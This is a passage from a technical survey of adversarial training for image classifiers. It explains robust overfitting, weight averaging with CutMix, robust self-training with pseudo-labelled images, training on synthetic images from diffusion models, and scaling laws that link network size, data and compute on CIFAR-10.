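| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

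Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the curves smoother, but the peaks were lower and the decline still occurred. Larger networks did not prevent the decline either, although they generally reached higher robust accuracy both at the peak and at the end.

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. It keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out validation images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this. The ResNet-18 they selected had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% of the epoch that did best on that set.

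Early stopping also explains much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% for their TRADES network, measured at an epoch near the peak. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training reached 57.7% at its own best epoch, with the same architecture and test attack. Both best epochs were chosen on the test images, so the 56.6% and 57.7% figures may be slightly too high.

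Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights; Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image; and MixUp, which blends two images and their labels. Robust accuracy at the end of training was between 44.8% and 51.2%. Combining these methods with early stopping improved little on early stopping alone. Only adding 500,000 images with pseudo-labels, which are labels assigned by a model, clearly helped. Robust accuracy then reached 59.8% at the best epoch, but it varied so much between epochs that the average at the end was only 52.9%.

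Lee and Chung's finding that student networks memorise images without a learnable robust pattern suggests one reason for the decline.

### Weight averaging and CutMix

Augmentation does help adversarial training in combination with weight averaging, as Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021). Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and moves it slightly towards the current weights θ after every update:

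θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Testing uses only the averaged copy. With τ = 0.999, this copy reflects roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs in these experiments.

The averaged network works somewhat like a group of networks whose predictions are combined. Combining predictions helps most when the members are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes averaging less effective, because the most recent weights are worse than earlier ones and including them worsens the averaged network.

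CutMix replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another. It kept robust accuracy about level late in training, though successive versions of the network made different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions from one run. Of the 10,000 test images, each version failed on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly under attack.

The table shows robust accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The test combined two of AutoAttack's PGD attacks with another strong attack, MultiTargeted, which tries to make the model mistake each image for every wrong class in turn. Padding and cropping, the usual augmentation, shifts each image by a few pixels.

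| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Padding and cropping | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.5% |

CutMix alone was slightly worse than padding and cropping, which explains why earlier researchers had concluded that it did not help. Weight averaging added 0.8 points with padding and cropping but 5.0 with CutMix. With padding and cropping, robust accuracy peaked with a short average (τ = 0.9925, or about 130 updates), while with CutMix, longer averages always did better in the range tested.

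MixUp gained only 0.9 points over padding and cropping when both used weight averaging. It worked best when one of the two blended images was barely visible. Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, whereas CutMix preserves it within each patch.

CutMix also helped larger networks, raising robust accuracy from 57.2% to 60.1% on WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy also rose for the WideResNets but fell from 83.1% to 80.6% for ResNet-18, which may have been too small to fit the more varied images. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose by only half a point. SVHN photographs often contain several digits, so a pasted patch can easily make the label ambiguous.

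Both techniques add very little compute to each training step. They improve robustness rather than speed, however, and these runs lasted 400 epochs.

Real images improved robustness more than augmentation did. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the work, Rebuffi and colleagues report that the best previous CIFAR-10 networks reached 57.1% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.9% with additional unlabelled images. CutMix closed about a third of that gap. With 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, robust overfitting disappeared, and weight averaging still improved the result.

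### Training on images without labels

Collecting images is much cheaper than labelling them, and the stability term in the TRADES loss needs no labels. Two groups independently used unlabelled images for robust training in 2019. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, called their method robust self-training. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
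2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, usually giving each pseudo-labelled image less weight.

The first classifier doesn't have to be robust, because it only labels unmodified images. In the Gaussian example above, a classifier built from one labelled example is over 99.9% accurate on clean data. It could label the next ten examples almost perfectly, and averaging them would give about 99.8% robust accuracy. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that, for the Gaussian model in general, one labelled example is enough if there are also on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones.

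For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They labelled these images with a classifier that was 96.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. During adversarial training with the TRADES loss, half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the new images, so each new image was used only about ten times. The robust accuracies below are for the most effective attack tried on each network, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

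| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training, same extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

The extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy, but robustness improved only with adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues measured these results with PGD and one other gradient attack, so the true robust accuracies may be lower. They also trained networks with random noise instead of attacks, using a method that mathematically guarantees a level of accuracy. The extra images raised the accuracy guaranteed against any ℓ∞ attack of size 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

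SVHN's 531,000 extra images already have labels, so researchers could use them to measure how much missing labels matter. Training on the 73,000 core images alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead raised it to 86.4%.

Uesato and colleagues found much the same when they kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated 32,000 others as unlabelled. Their best method combined fixed pseudo-labels with a second loss that penalises differences between the network's current predictions for the clean and perturbed versions of an image.

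| Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 32.5% |
| 4,000 | 32,000 | 54.1% |
| 36,000 | 0 | 55.5% |

Robust training can tolerate many wrong pseudo-labels. When Uesato and colleagues replaced correct labels with random wrong ones, robust accuracy barely changed until about 20% were wrong, and it fell by less than ten points even at 50%. They suggested that a wrongly labelled image can still teach the network to give the same answer for slightly altered versions of that image. The previous section described harm from label errors, but that harm arises when a network fits every wrong label exactly.

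### Irrelevant images and a withdrawn dataset

Unlabelled images help less if they do not belong to any of the classes. In the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues showed that if only a share α of the unlabelled examples is relevant, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α². If half are relevant, the learner needs four times as many unlabelled examples, including twice as many relevant ones. In experiments on CIFAR-10, however, robust accuracy still improved noticeably when only half of the extra images were relevant.

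Adding images can do harm if they are a poor match. Uesato and colleagues searched 80 Million Tiny Images for pictures from web queries that matched the CIFAR-10 classes, and kept those that an ordinary classifier labeled with the highest confidence. The table gives the results for WideResNets of depth 34.

| Extra images | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
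| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered all three accuracies, which Uesato and colleagues attributed to a larger share of unsuitable images. With 200,000 images, the gain over TRADES was 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.8 points under the stronger one. A much deeper network trained on the same images reached 56.3% under the stronger attack, so the smaller network may not have had the capacity to use all the data.

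Carmon and colleagues had no such drop with 500,000 images, possibly because they selected them differently. Their selection classifier had an eleventh class for images outside the CIFAR-10 categories. A classifier with only the ten original classes has to assign every image to one of them, and it can be confident about an image that fits none. Even with the better selection, returns diminished, and the first 100,000 images provided about half of the gain from all 500,000. Carmon and colleagues cautioned, however, that their training settings made this trend hard to measure.

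Both groups depended on 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that is no longer available. Its creators had collected it automatically, using tens of thousands of search words and no human filtering. In 2020 they withdrew it because it contained derogatory category names and offensive pictures, and they asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. CIFAR-10, a small subset labelled and checked by hand, remained in use. Anyone who now wants hundreds of thousands more images like those in CIFAR-10 needs another source, such as a generative model.

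## Adding synthetic images from generative models

A generative model learns from a set of images to produce new ones like them. Because it can produce as many images as an experiment needs, it was a natural replacement for the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used generators trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Their best classifier reached 66.1% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, about the same as the best earlier network, which had used extra real images.

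### From the training set to a mixed batch

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the original training images.
2. Sample a large number of synthetic images, usually a million or more, and store them.
3. Label each one. The classifier can assign a pseudo-label, or a class-conditional generator can produce an image of a requested class.
4. If necessary, keep only the images that the classifier assigns to their class with the most confidence.
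5. Fill every training batch with fixed shares of real and synthetic images, attack all of them with PGD, and update the weights of the robust network.

The robust network therefore minimises

α · E_real[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)] + (1 − α) · E_syn[max L(f_θ(x + δ), ŷ)]

where α is the share of real images, ŷ is the label of a synthetic image, and each maximum is over the perturbations δ within the budget. In practice, the TRADES loss often takes the place of L.

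Adding synthetic images does not have to make an epoch longer. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept each CIFAR-10 epoch at 50,000 images. When the fraction of real images, α, was 0.3, each epoch had 15,000 real images and 35,000 synthetic ones. Enlarging the synthetic set only made each synthetic image appear less often.

### Blurry samples from a simple generator

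Gowal and colleagues first tried a crude generator. For each class, they reduced each of the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers, calculated the mean and covariance of these numbers, and drew 100,000 new sets of 200 from the matching normal distribution. Converting these sets back into pixels gave extremely blurry pictures.

The images improved robustness even though they were blurry. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on real images alone had 54.4% robust accuracy. Adding the blurry images raised this by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real, about as much as TRADES or weight averaging contributes. Robustness improved when real images made up between 50% and 90% of each batch, and fell when they made up less than 50%.

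Gowal and colleagues attributed the gain to how the added images relate to the training images. MixUp's blended images stay close to the training set. Samples from the normal distribution are poor images, but they vary widely and do not repeat the training images.

### Why coverage matters as well as image quality

The researchers then compared four better generators. VDVAE, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress images into codes and to decode random codes into new images. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, classifies as real. DDPM, a diffusion model, learns to remove noise from images, then produces new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

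A common measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses an existing image network, Inception, to turn every image into a list of features, then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the real and synthetic sets:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_syn‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_syn − 2(Σ_real Σ_syn)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values are better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero.

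A generator that merely copied the training set would get an almost perfect FID but add nothing. Gowal and colleagues therefore took 10,000 samples from each generator and, using the same kind of features as FID, found each sample's nearest neighbour among the other samples, the training images and the test images. The table shows how often that neighbour was another sample. For an ideal generator, this would happen about a third of the time, with the rest divided equally between training and test images. The coverage column gives the share of test images that were the closest test image to at least one sample. With real training images in place of samples, this share was 52%.

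| Source of synthetic images | FID | Nearest neighbour is another sample | Coverage of test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 54.4% |
| Normal distribution per class | 117.6 | 99.7% | 12.2% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 75.9% | 33.8% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 70.2% | 39.1% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 44.7% | 48.3% | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 41.5% | 49.1% | 60.7% |

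StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM, but robust accuracy was 2.6 points lower with its images. DDPM had slightly better coverage, and its samples were a little less likely to cluster together. These differences are small, and distance between features is only a rough measure of similarity, so they may not explain the whole gap in robust accuracy.

Generated images need to cover the range of real images because adversarial training makes a network's predictions stable only around the images it trains on. If a generator produced perfect pictures of poodles but no other dogs, the network could learn to resist attacks on poodles and remain vulnerable on terriers. BigGAN had a similar problem. A network trained only on its samples had about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN samples but 43.3% on real test images. With DDPM samples, robust accuracy was about 64% on new samples and 58.4% on real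 test images. BigGAN's images were easier to classify robustly, probably because they varied so little.

Filtering by classifier confidence can also affect coverage. It improved VDVAE's FID from 36.9 to 26.4 but worsened BigGAN's from 11.1 to 13.8. This may be because the filter removed VDVAE's worst images but mostly removed BigGAN's unusual ones.

### The mixing ratio

Real images have the right content and reliable labels, but there are few of them, so the best proportion of real images depends on the generator. It was 80% for the blurry pictures. For the newer diffusion model that Wang and colleagues used, it was 30% with a million synthetic images and 20% with more.

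The ratio of real to synthetic images matters less when the synthetic images are good. With five million synthetic images, changing the real share from 30% to 20% raised robust accuracy by only about 0.1 to 0.2 points in three comparisons. Training on a million DDPM images and no real ones gave 58.4% robust accuracy, compared with 54.4% for training on only the 50,000 real images used to train DDPM.

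### A better diffusion model

Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure but replaced DDPM with EDM, a 2022 diffusion model that produces better images in about 20 steps. The table compares their WideResNet-70-16 networks under AutoAttack with the previous best networks trained without extra real data.

| Dataset | Generator and number of images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
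|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DDPM, 100 million (previous best) | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM, 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | DDPM, 1 million (previous best) | 800 | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | EDM, 1 million | 400 | 70.21% | 38.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | EDM, 50 million | 2,000 | 75.22% | 42.67% |

Robust accuracy rose by 4.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.03 on CIFAR-100, and both networks beat earlier ones trained with extra real images. The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairly even, since the new network used half as many synthetic images and the same number of epochs. On CIFAR-100, only about half of the gain came with the same number of synthetic images, and the rest came from using 50 times as many and training for longer.

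Synthetic images also help without TRADES. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) used a training method that controls how the decision boundary moves. Adding ten million EDM images raised the model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points and its clean accuracy by about eight.

### What FID and class labels contribute

To test the effect of image quality, Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps EDM took to produce each image. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on a million images from each setting, with and without class conditioning. The results of five training runs with the standard setting had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points.

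| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy, class-conditional | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each version of the generator, a lower FID went with higher robust accuracy. FID was less reliable for comparing the two versions, since the class-conditional images made in 10 steps had a worse FID than the unconditional ones made in 20 but gave better results. This is probably because the requested class is a more accurate label than a classifier's prediction.

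This helps reconcile Wang and colleagues' recommendation of a low FID with the finding in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) that FID does not predict which generator will help most. FID can rank settings of one generator correctly and still misrank different kinds of generator, as it did with StyleGAN2 and DDPM.

Sehwag and colleagues proposed another measure, ARC. They train a network to tell real images from synthetic ones while an attacker perturbs both. Without the attacker the test is useless, because even a four-layer network separates the two kinds almost perfectly. With the attacker, accuracy falls towards 50% as the budget grows, and it falls sooner if the two sets are close together. In symbols,

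ARC = ∫₀^∞ (A(ε) − ½) dε

where A(ε) is the accuracy of the best such network at budget ε. Suppose all real images were at one point and all synthetic ones at another, 0.2 away. The network could tell them apart perfectly until the budget reached 0.1, when the attacker could move both to the midpoint. ARC would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a quarter of the distance. Unlike FID, ARC correctly ranked the generators that Sehwag and colleagues tested, and diffusion models came out ahead of GANs. Choosing the individual synthetic images that were hardest to tell from real ones brought a further improvement.

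### The number of images and robust overfitting

With enough synthetic images, robust overfitting disappeared. The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs.

| Synthetic images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
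| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Going from one million to 50 million images added only about one point. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the network's limited capacity, but training length must also have mattered. At 35,000 synthetic images per epoch, 400 epochs use at most 14 million images, so most of the 50 million were never used. With 20 million images and larger batches, the same architecture's final robust accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Without synthetic images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered peak robust accuracy.

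Synthetic images thus improve robustness by making longer training worthwhile, which adds to the training time. The network without them peaked before epoch 100. By Wang and colleagues' timings, generating 50 million class-conditional images also takes about 440 hours on a single A100 graphics card. That is more than the roughly 370 hours needed to train the WideResNet-28-10 on them for 1,600 epochs, but only a sixth of the 2,650 hours for the record WideResNet-70-16. Other researchers can reuse the images, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still trained on the sets of one, 20 and 50 million that Wang and colleagues had released.

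### How can a generator add anything?

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 knows nothing about cats that is not already in the CIFAR-10 images or its own design. Given the training set, its output depends only on random numbers. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then implies that

I(truth; real and synthetic images) = I(truth; real images)

where I measures how much the images reveal about the true distribution. On this argument, extra real images can teach a network something new, but synthetic ones cannot.

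The objection is entirely right in the Gaussian model from the previous section. Suppose a generator estimates the class mean θ by averaging ten labelled examples, then produces a million new ones around that estimate. An averaging classifier trained on the million examples gets almost exactly the same weights as it would from the original ten, whereas a million real examples would have brought the weights close to θ. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound also covers every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator first, so if the original data are too few for any algorithm to learn a robust classifier, adding synthetic data cannot make them sufficient.

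But the objection holds only if the classifier already makes full use of its training set, and classifiers trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 do not. The network in the table above lost nine points of robust accuracy from training too long on the same images, although the information in them had not changed. Synthetic images can help a classifier use that information better in several ways.

One explanation for why synthetic images help is regularisation, because they make it harder for the network to fit the noise in particular images. Over 400 epochs without synthetic data, the network trains on each real image 400 times. With a million synthetic images and α = 0.3, it trains on each real image about 120 times and each synthetic one about 14 times. In the CIFAR-10 record run, each of the 50 million synthetic images appeared less than twice on average. Wang and colleagues found that adding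 synthetic data lowered accuracy on training images and raised it on test images. Without synthetic data, accuracy under attack had been almost 60 points higher on training images than on test images.

Regularisation alone can account for part of the gain from synthetic images. In the earlier experiments with weight averaging, switching to CutMix raised robust accuracy about half as much as adding DDPM images did. CutMix and synthetic images also seem to have overlapping effects. When Wang and colleagues added CutMix to a million EDM images, robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%.

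The generator also interpolates between training images. Its architecture and training method build in assumptions about how images vary, which add information that the dataset doesn't contain. If these assumptions are good, the generator will produce plausible images that the dataset lacks. The nearest-neighbour test supports this for DDPM, whose samples were closest to a test image about as often (29.2%) as to a training image (29.3%). For MixUp, 4% of samples were closest to a test image and 90% to a training image.

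A steady supply of new samples then lets the classifier learn what the generator has learned, though sampling may not be the most efficient way to transfer this knowledge. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also trained classifiers to match the internal representations of a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, this improved robustness even though the same diffusion model had produced the synthetic images, so the classifier had evidently not learned everything useful from the images alone.

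### When the benefit should carry over to real images

Gowal and colleagues worked out conditions under which training on synthetic images alone would produce a classifier as robust as training on the true distribution. Rebuffi and colleagues had outlined them earlier the same year. For a network with unlimited capacity, there are three:

- The classifier that assigns the labels is correct on every realistic image.
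- The generator never produces an adversarial example for that classifier.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

For a network with limited capacity, the third condition becomes a requirement that the generator match the true distribution exactly, because fitting unrealistic images would take up capacity needed for realistic ones.

No real generator fully meets these conditions, but robustness declines gradually when they fail. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with DDPM images reached 60.7% robust accuracy when the classifier that labelled them was 95.7% accurate, and 58.2% when it was 74.5% accurate. To test coverage and capacity, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN's output as the true distribution. They trained networks on 99% blurry images and 1% BigGAN images, then tested them on new BigGAN images. When the 1% included all ten classes, a WideResNet-70-16 was 17.4 points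 more robust than a ResNet-18. A large network can therefore make better use of a poor generator, provided that the generator's occasional realistic images cover every class.

Strictly speaking, even the blurry pictures fail the coverage condition. They vary in only 200 directions per class, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so nearly all real images lie outside what this generator can produce. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, studied how such gaps affect ordinary two-class classifiers. If the synthetic distribution covers the real one, and no kind of real image is too rare among the synthetic ones, adding synthetic data lowers error rates on real data much as adding real data would. If part of the real distribution is uncovered, a flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic images and almost always wrong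 on the uncovered real ones, even when the two distributions are extremely close.

They also built a classifier that succeeds on synthetic images and fails on real ones. Their dataset contained 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, and 32,200 synthetic counterparts from four recent image generators. A network trained on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones had 0.5% error on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. This training setup would not arise by accident. Across 90 ordinary architectures trained only on synthetic images, error on synthetic images predicted error on real ones well, with a squared correlation of up to 0.92. However, a test on synthetic images could not detect a network that fails only on real ones.

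Odunlami and colleagues recovered a guarantee by limiting how fast the classifier's score can change. Suppose the classifier labels a synthetic image correctly with a score of 2, the ideal classifier also gives it a score of 2, and neither score can change by more than 4 per unit of distance. Both scores then keep the same sign for any real image less than 0.5 away, so the two classifiers give the same answer. The classifier can therefore do worse than the ideal one only on real images outside all such regions.

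Robust training pursues a similar kind of stability, and a theorem by Sehwag and colleagues suggests why it may suit synthetic data. They define a classifier's average robustness, Rob, as the mean distance from an example to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. For real and synthetic distributions with the same class proportions,

|Rob(real) − Rob(synthetic)| ≤ W

where W is the average distance between real and synthetic images of the same class when each is paired with a counterpart as cheaply as possible. If W is 0.01 and the average robustness on synthetic images is 0.1, it must be at least 0.09 on real ones. A classifier that was wrong on every real image would have an average robustness of zero there, and so at most 0.01 on synthetic images. Testing its robustness, unlike its accuracy, would expose it without any real images.

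This guarantee is useful only if W is small compared with the robustness achieved, and W is generally hard to calculate from samples. Robustness therefore still has to be tested on real images, as it was for all the CIFAR-10 results above.

### Generators trained on more data

A generator that has learned from images outside the classifier's training set can add information that the set lacks. The objection that synthetic images add no new information therefore does not apply to it, and its results should be grouped with those from extra real data.

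Results on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small training images in 200 of ImageNet's classes, show how much this can matter. The table gives results for a WideResNet-28-10 against AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Both generators are versions of EDM, and each supplied a million images.

| Generator's training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No generator | 51.6% | 21.6% |
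| TinyImageNet | 53.6% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet | 65.2% | 31.3% |

The generator trained on TinyImageNet alone added 1.8 points of robust accuracy, while the one trained on ImageNet added 9.7. The two runs also used different mixing ratios, but such differences had little effect on CIFAR-10, so most of the larger gain probably came from the extra images used to train the generator. Gowal and colleagues also used an ImageNet generator for their TinyImageNet result of 26.7%, so that figure does not show how much synthetic data helps without extra real images.

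A generator trained on ImageNet has no such advantage when ImageNet is also the training set. Gowal and colleagues added five million synthetic images to ImageNet and tested with a perturbation budget of 4/255. After 200 epochs, robust accuracy rose from 44.4% to 45.3% for a ResNet-152 and from 42.6% to 42.8% for a ResNet-50. They took the ResNet-50's smaller gain as a sign that it lacked the capacity to benefit. ImageNet is also much larger than CIFAR-10, which leaves less for a generator to add.

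## Scaling data, model size and compute in adversarial training

Extra synthetic images help less when a network is too small to learn from them, and a larger network needs more images to avoid robust overfitting. Enlarging the network and adding images both increase the compute needed for training, so the two must be balanced when compute is fixed. Bartoldson and colleagues studied this tradeoff on CIFAR-10 by fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

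### A formula for the loss under attack

With the fitted constants filled in, the formula is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and FID measures how far the synthetic images are from real ones. L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and the third depends on neither. Worse synthetic images, which have a higher FID, make the third term larger and the second smaller, so adding data can reduce the loss by less.

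To fit the formula, the researchers trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Three generators, run with various numbers of sampling steps, produced seven levels of image quality, with FID from 1.65 to 35.54. With rare exceptions, a network trained on each image only once, so D counts distinct images.

The researchers fitted five of the seven constants to forty runs with the best images, and the two exponents on 1 + FID to runs at three other quality levels. The formula accurately predicted the loss at two further, held-out levels. It fitted the worst images poorly, so they also developed a more complicated version in which adding poor images stops helping sooner. They left out runs that trained small networks on very large datasets because these networks had higher losses than predicted, but including those runs barely changed the constants.

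A straight line fitted to the results converts loss into accuracy under PGD:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

For a network with 366 million weights trained on 500 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the loss are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which gives an accuracy of 73.6%. Four fifths of the loss comes from the third term, which neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce.

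### Dividing a compute budget

Bartoldson and colleagues found that the total number of operations in a training run was within 1% of

FLOPs ≈ 7,822 · N · D

The usual rule for training language models is 6 · N · D, where D counts tokens instead of images. Adversarial training accounts for only a factor of nine in the difference, since an iteration takes 27 forward passes instead of three. The rest arises because a convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, while a language model typically uses each weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass through WideResNet-70-16 takes 77.6 billion operations, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). That is about 290 for each of its 266 million weights, and 27 such passes take about 7,800 per weight.

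The best allocation minimises L while keeping N · D fixed. For a compute budget C, the formula gives

N ∝ C^0.48 and D ∝ C^0.52

The two exponents are similar because the loss falls at nearly the same rate with network size as with dataset size. With ten times the compute, the optimal run uses 10^0.48 ≈ 3.0 times as many weights and 10^0.52 ≈ 3.3 times as many images. For example, a run with 79 million weights and 340 million images would grow to about 240 million weights and 1.1 billion images.

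The exponents depend somewhat on the method and strongly on image quality. When Bartoldson and colleagues read the best settings directly from the training curves, they got 0.56 for model size and 0.43 for the number of images with one of the better generators. Adding many more images makes little sense if they are poor. For the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so ten times the compute would call for 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as many images.

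A network smaller than the optimal size for training can be better for use. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that a network half the optimal size could reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, by training on about 2.2 times as many images. The smaller network would take less compute and memory every time someone used it.

### Testing the formula with larger runs

All versions of the scaling law implied that the previous record network, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a smaller network with the same compute, then set a new record with more compute. Both runs used one real image for every seven synthetic ones. The image counts in the table include repeats, and the compute figures are calculated from the rule above.

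| Network | Weights | Training images | Compute (FLOPs) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, previous record | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16, new record | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |

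The smaller network was 0.9 points more robust than the previous record holder, with less than a third as many weights. The new record network added another 2.1 points using about seven times the compute. Another network reached 71.7% with 300 million synthetic images and no real ones, so the improvement over the previous record did not depend on mixing in real images.

The formula predicts 73.6% accuracy for the largest run, close to the actual 73.71%. But the prediction is for accuracy under PGD, while the actual figure is for AutoAttack, under which accuracy is usually about one point lower. The network therefore did slightly better than predicted, perhaps because an eighth of its training images were real.

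These runs also used better data, combining images from three generators, two of them better than the one used for the previous record. The comparison at equal compute therefore does not isolate the effect of the allocation. But when Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of several sizes at this budget, the larger ones were less accurate, as the formula predicts.

### The predicted ceiling

The third term of the formula limits accuracy. The table shows the accuracy under PGD, calculated from the published constants at the best ratio of N to D. The best generator in the experiments has an FID of 1.65, and an FID of zero represents an unlimited supply of images with the same statistics as real ones.

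| Compute (FLOPs) | FID 1.65 | FID 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 10²² | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 80.2% | 85.7% |
| 10³⁰ | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the remaining reducible loss, so the gains get smaller. At 10²¹ FLOPs, better images would help more than extra compute. Lowering their FID from 1.65 to zero would add 4.5 points, almost twice the gain from ten times the compute.

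Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance, about 90% in their study, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is about 700 million times the compute of their record run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. The formula gives a network with about 3 trillion weights, trained on 45 trillion small images. They concluded that scaling alone would be impractical and that progress would require better training methods and network designs.

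The ceiling is less certain than the predictions for nearby budgets. It relies on the straight line from loss to accuracy, which fits the measured networks well but cannot hold everywhere, since it would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss. The more complicated version of the formula has a constant term of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling from 90% to about 87% on the same line. All the experiments used WideResNets, and other network designs may have different constants.

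### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

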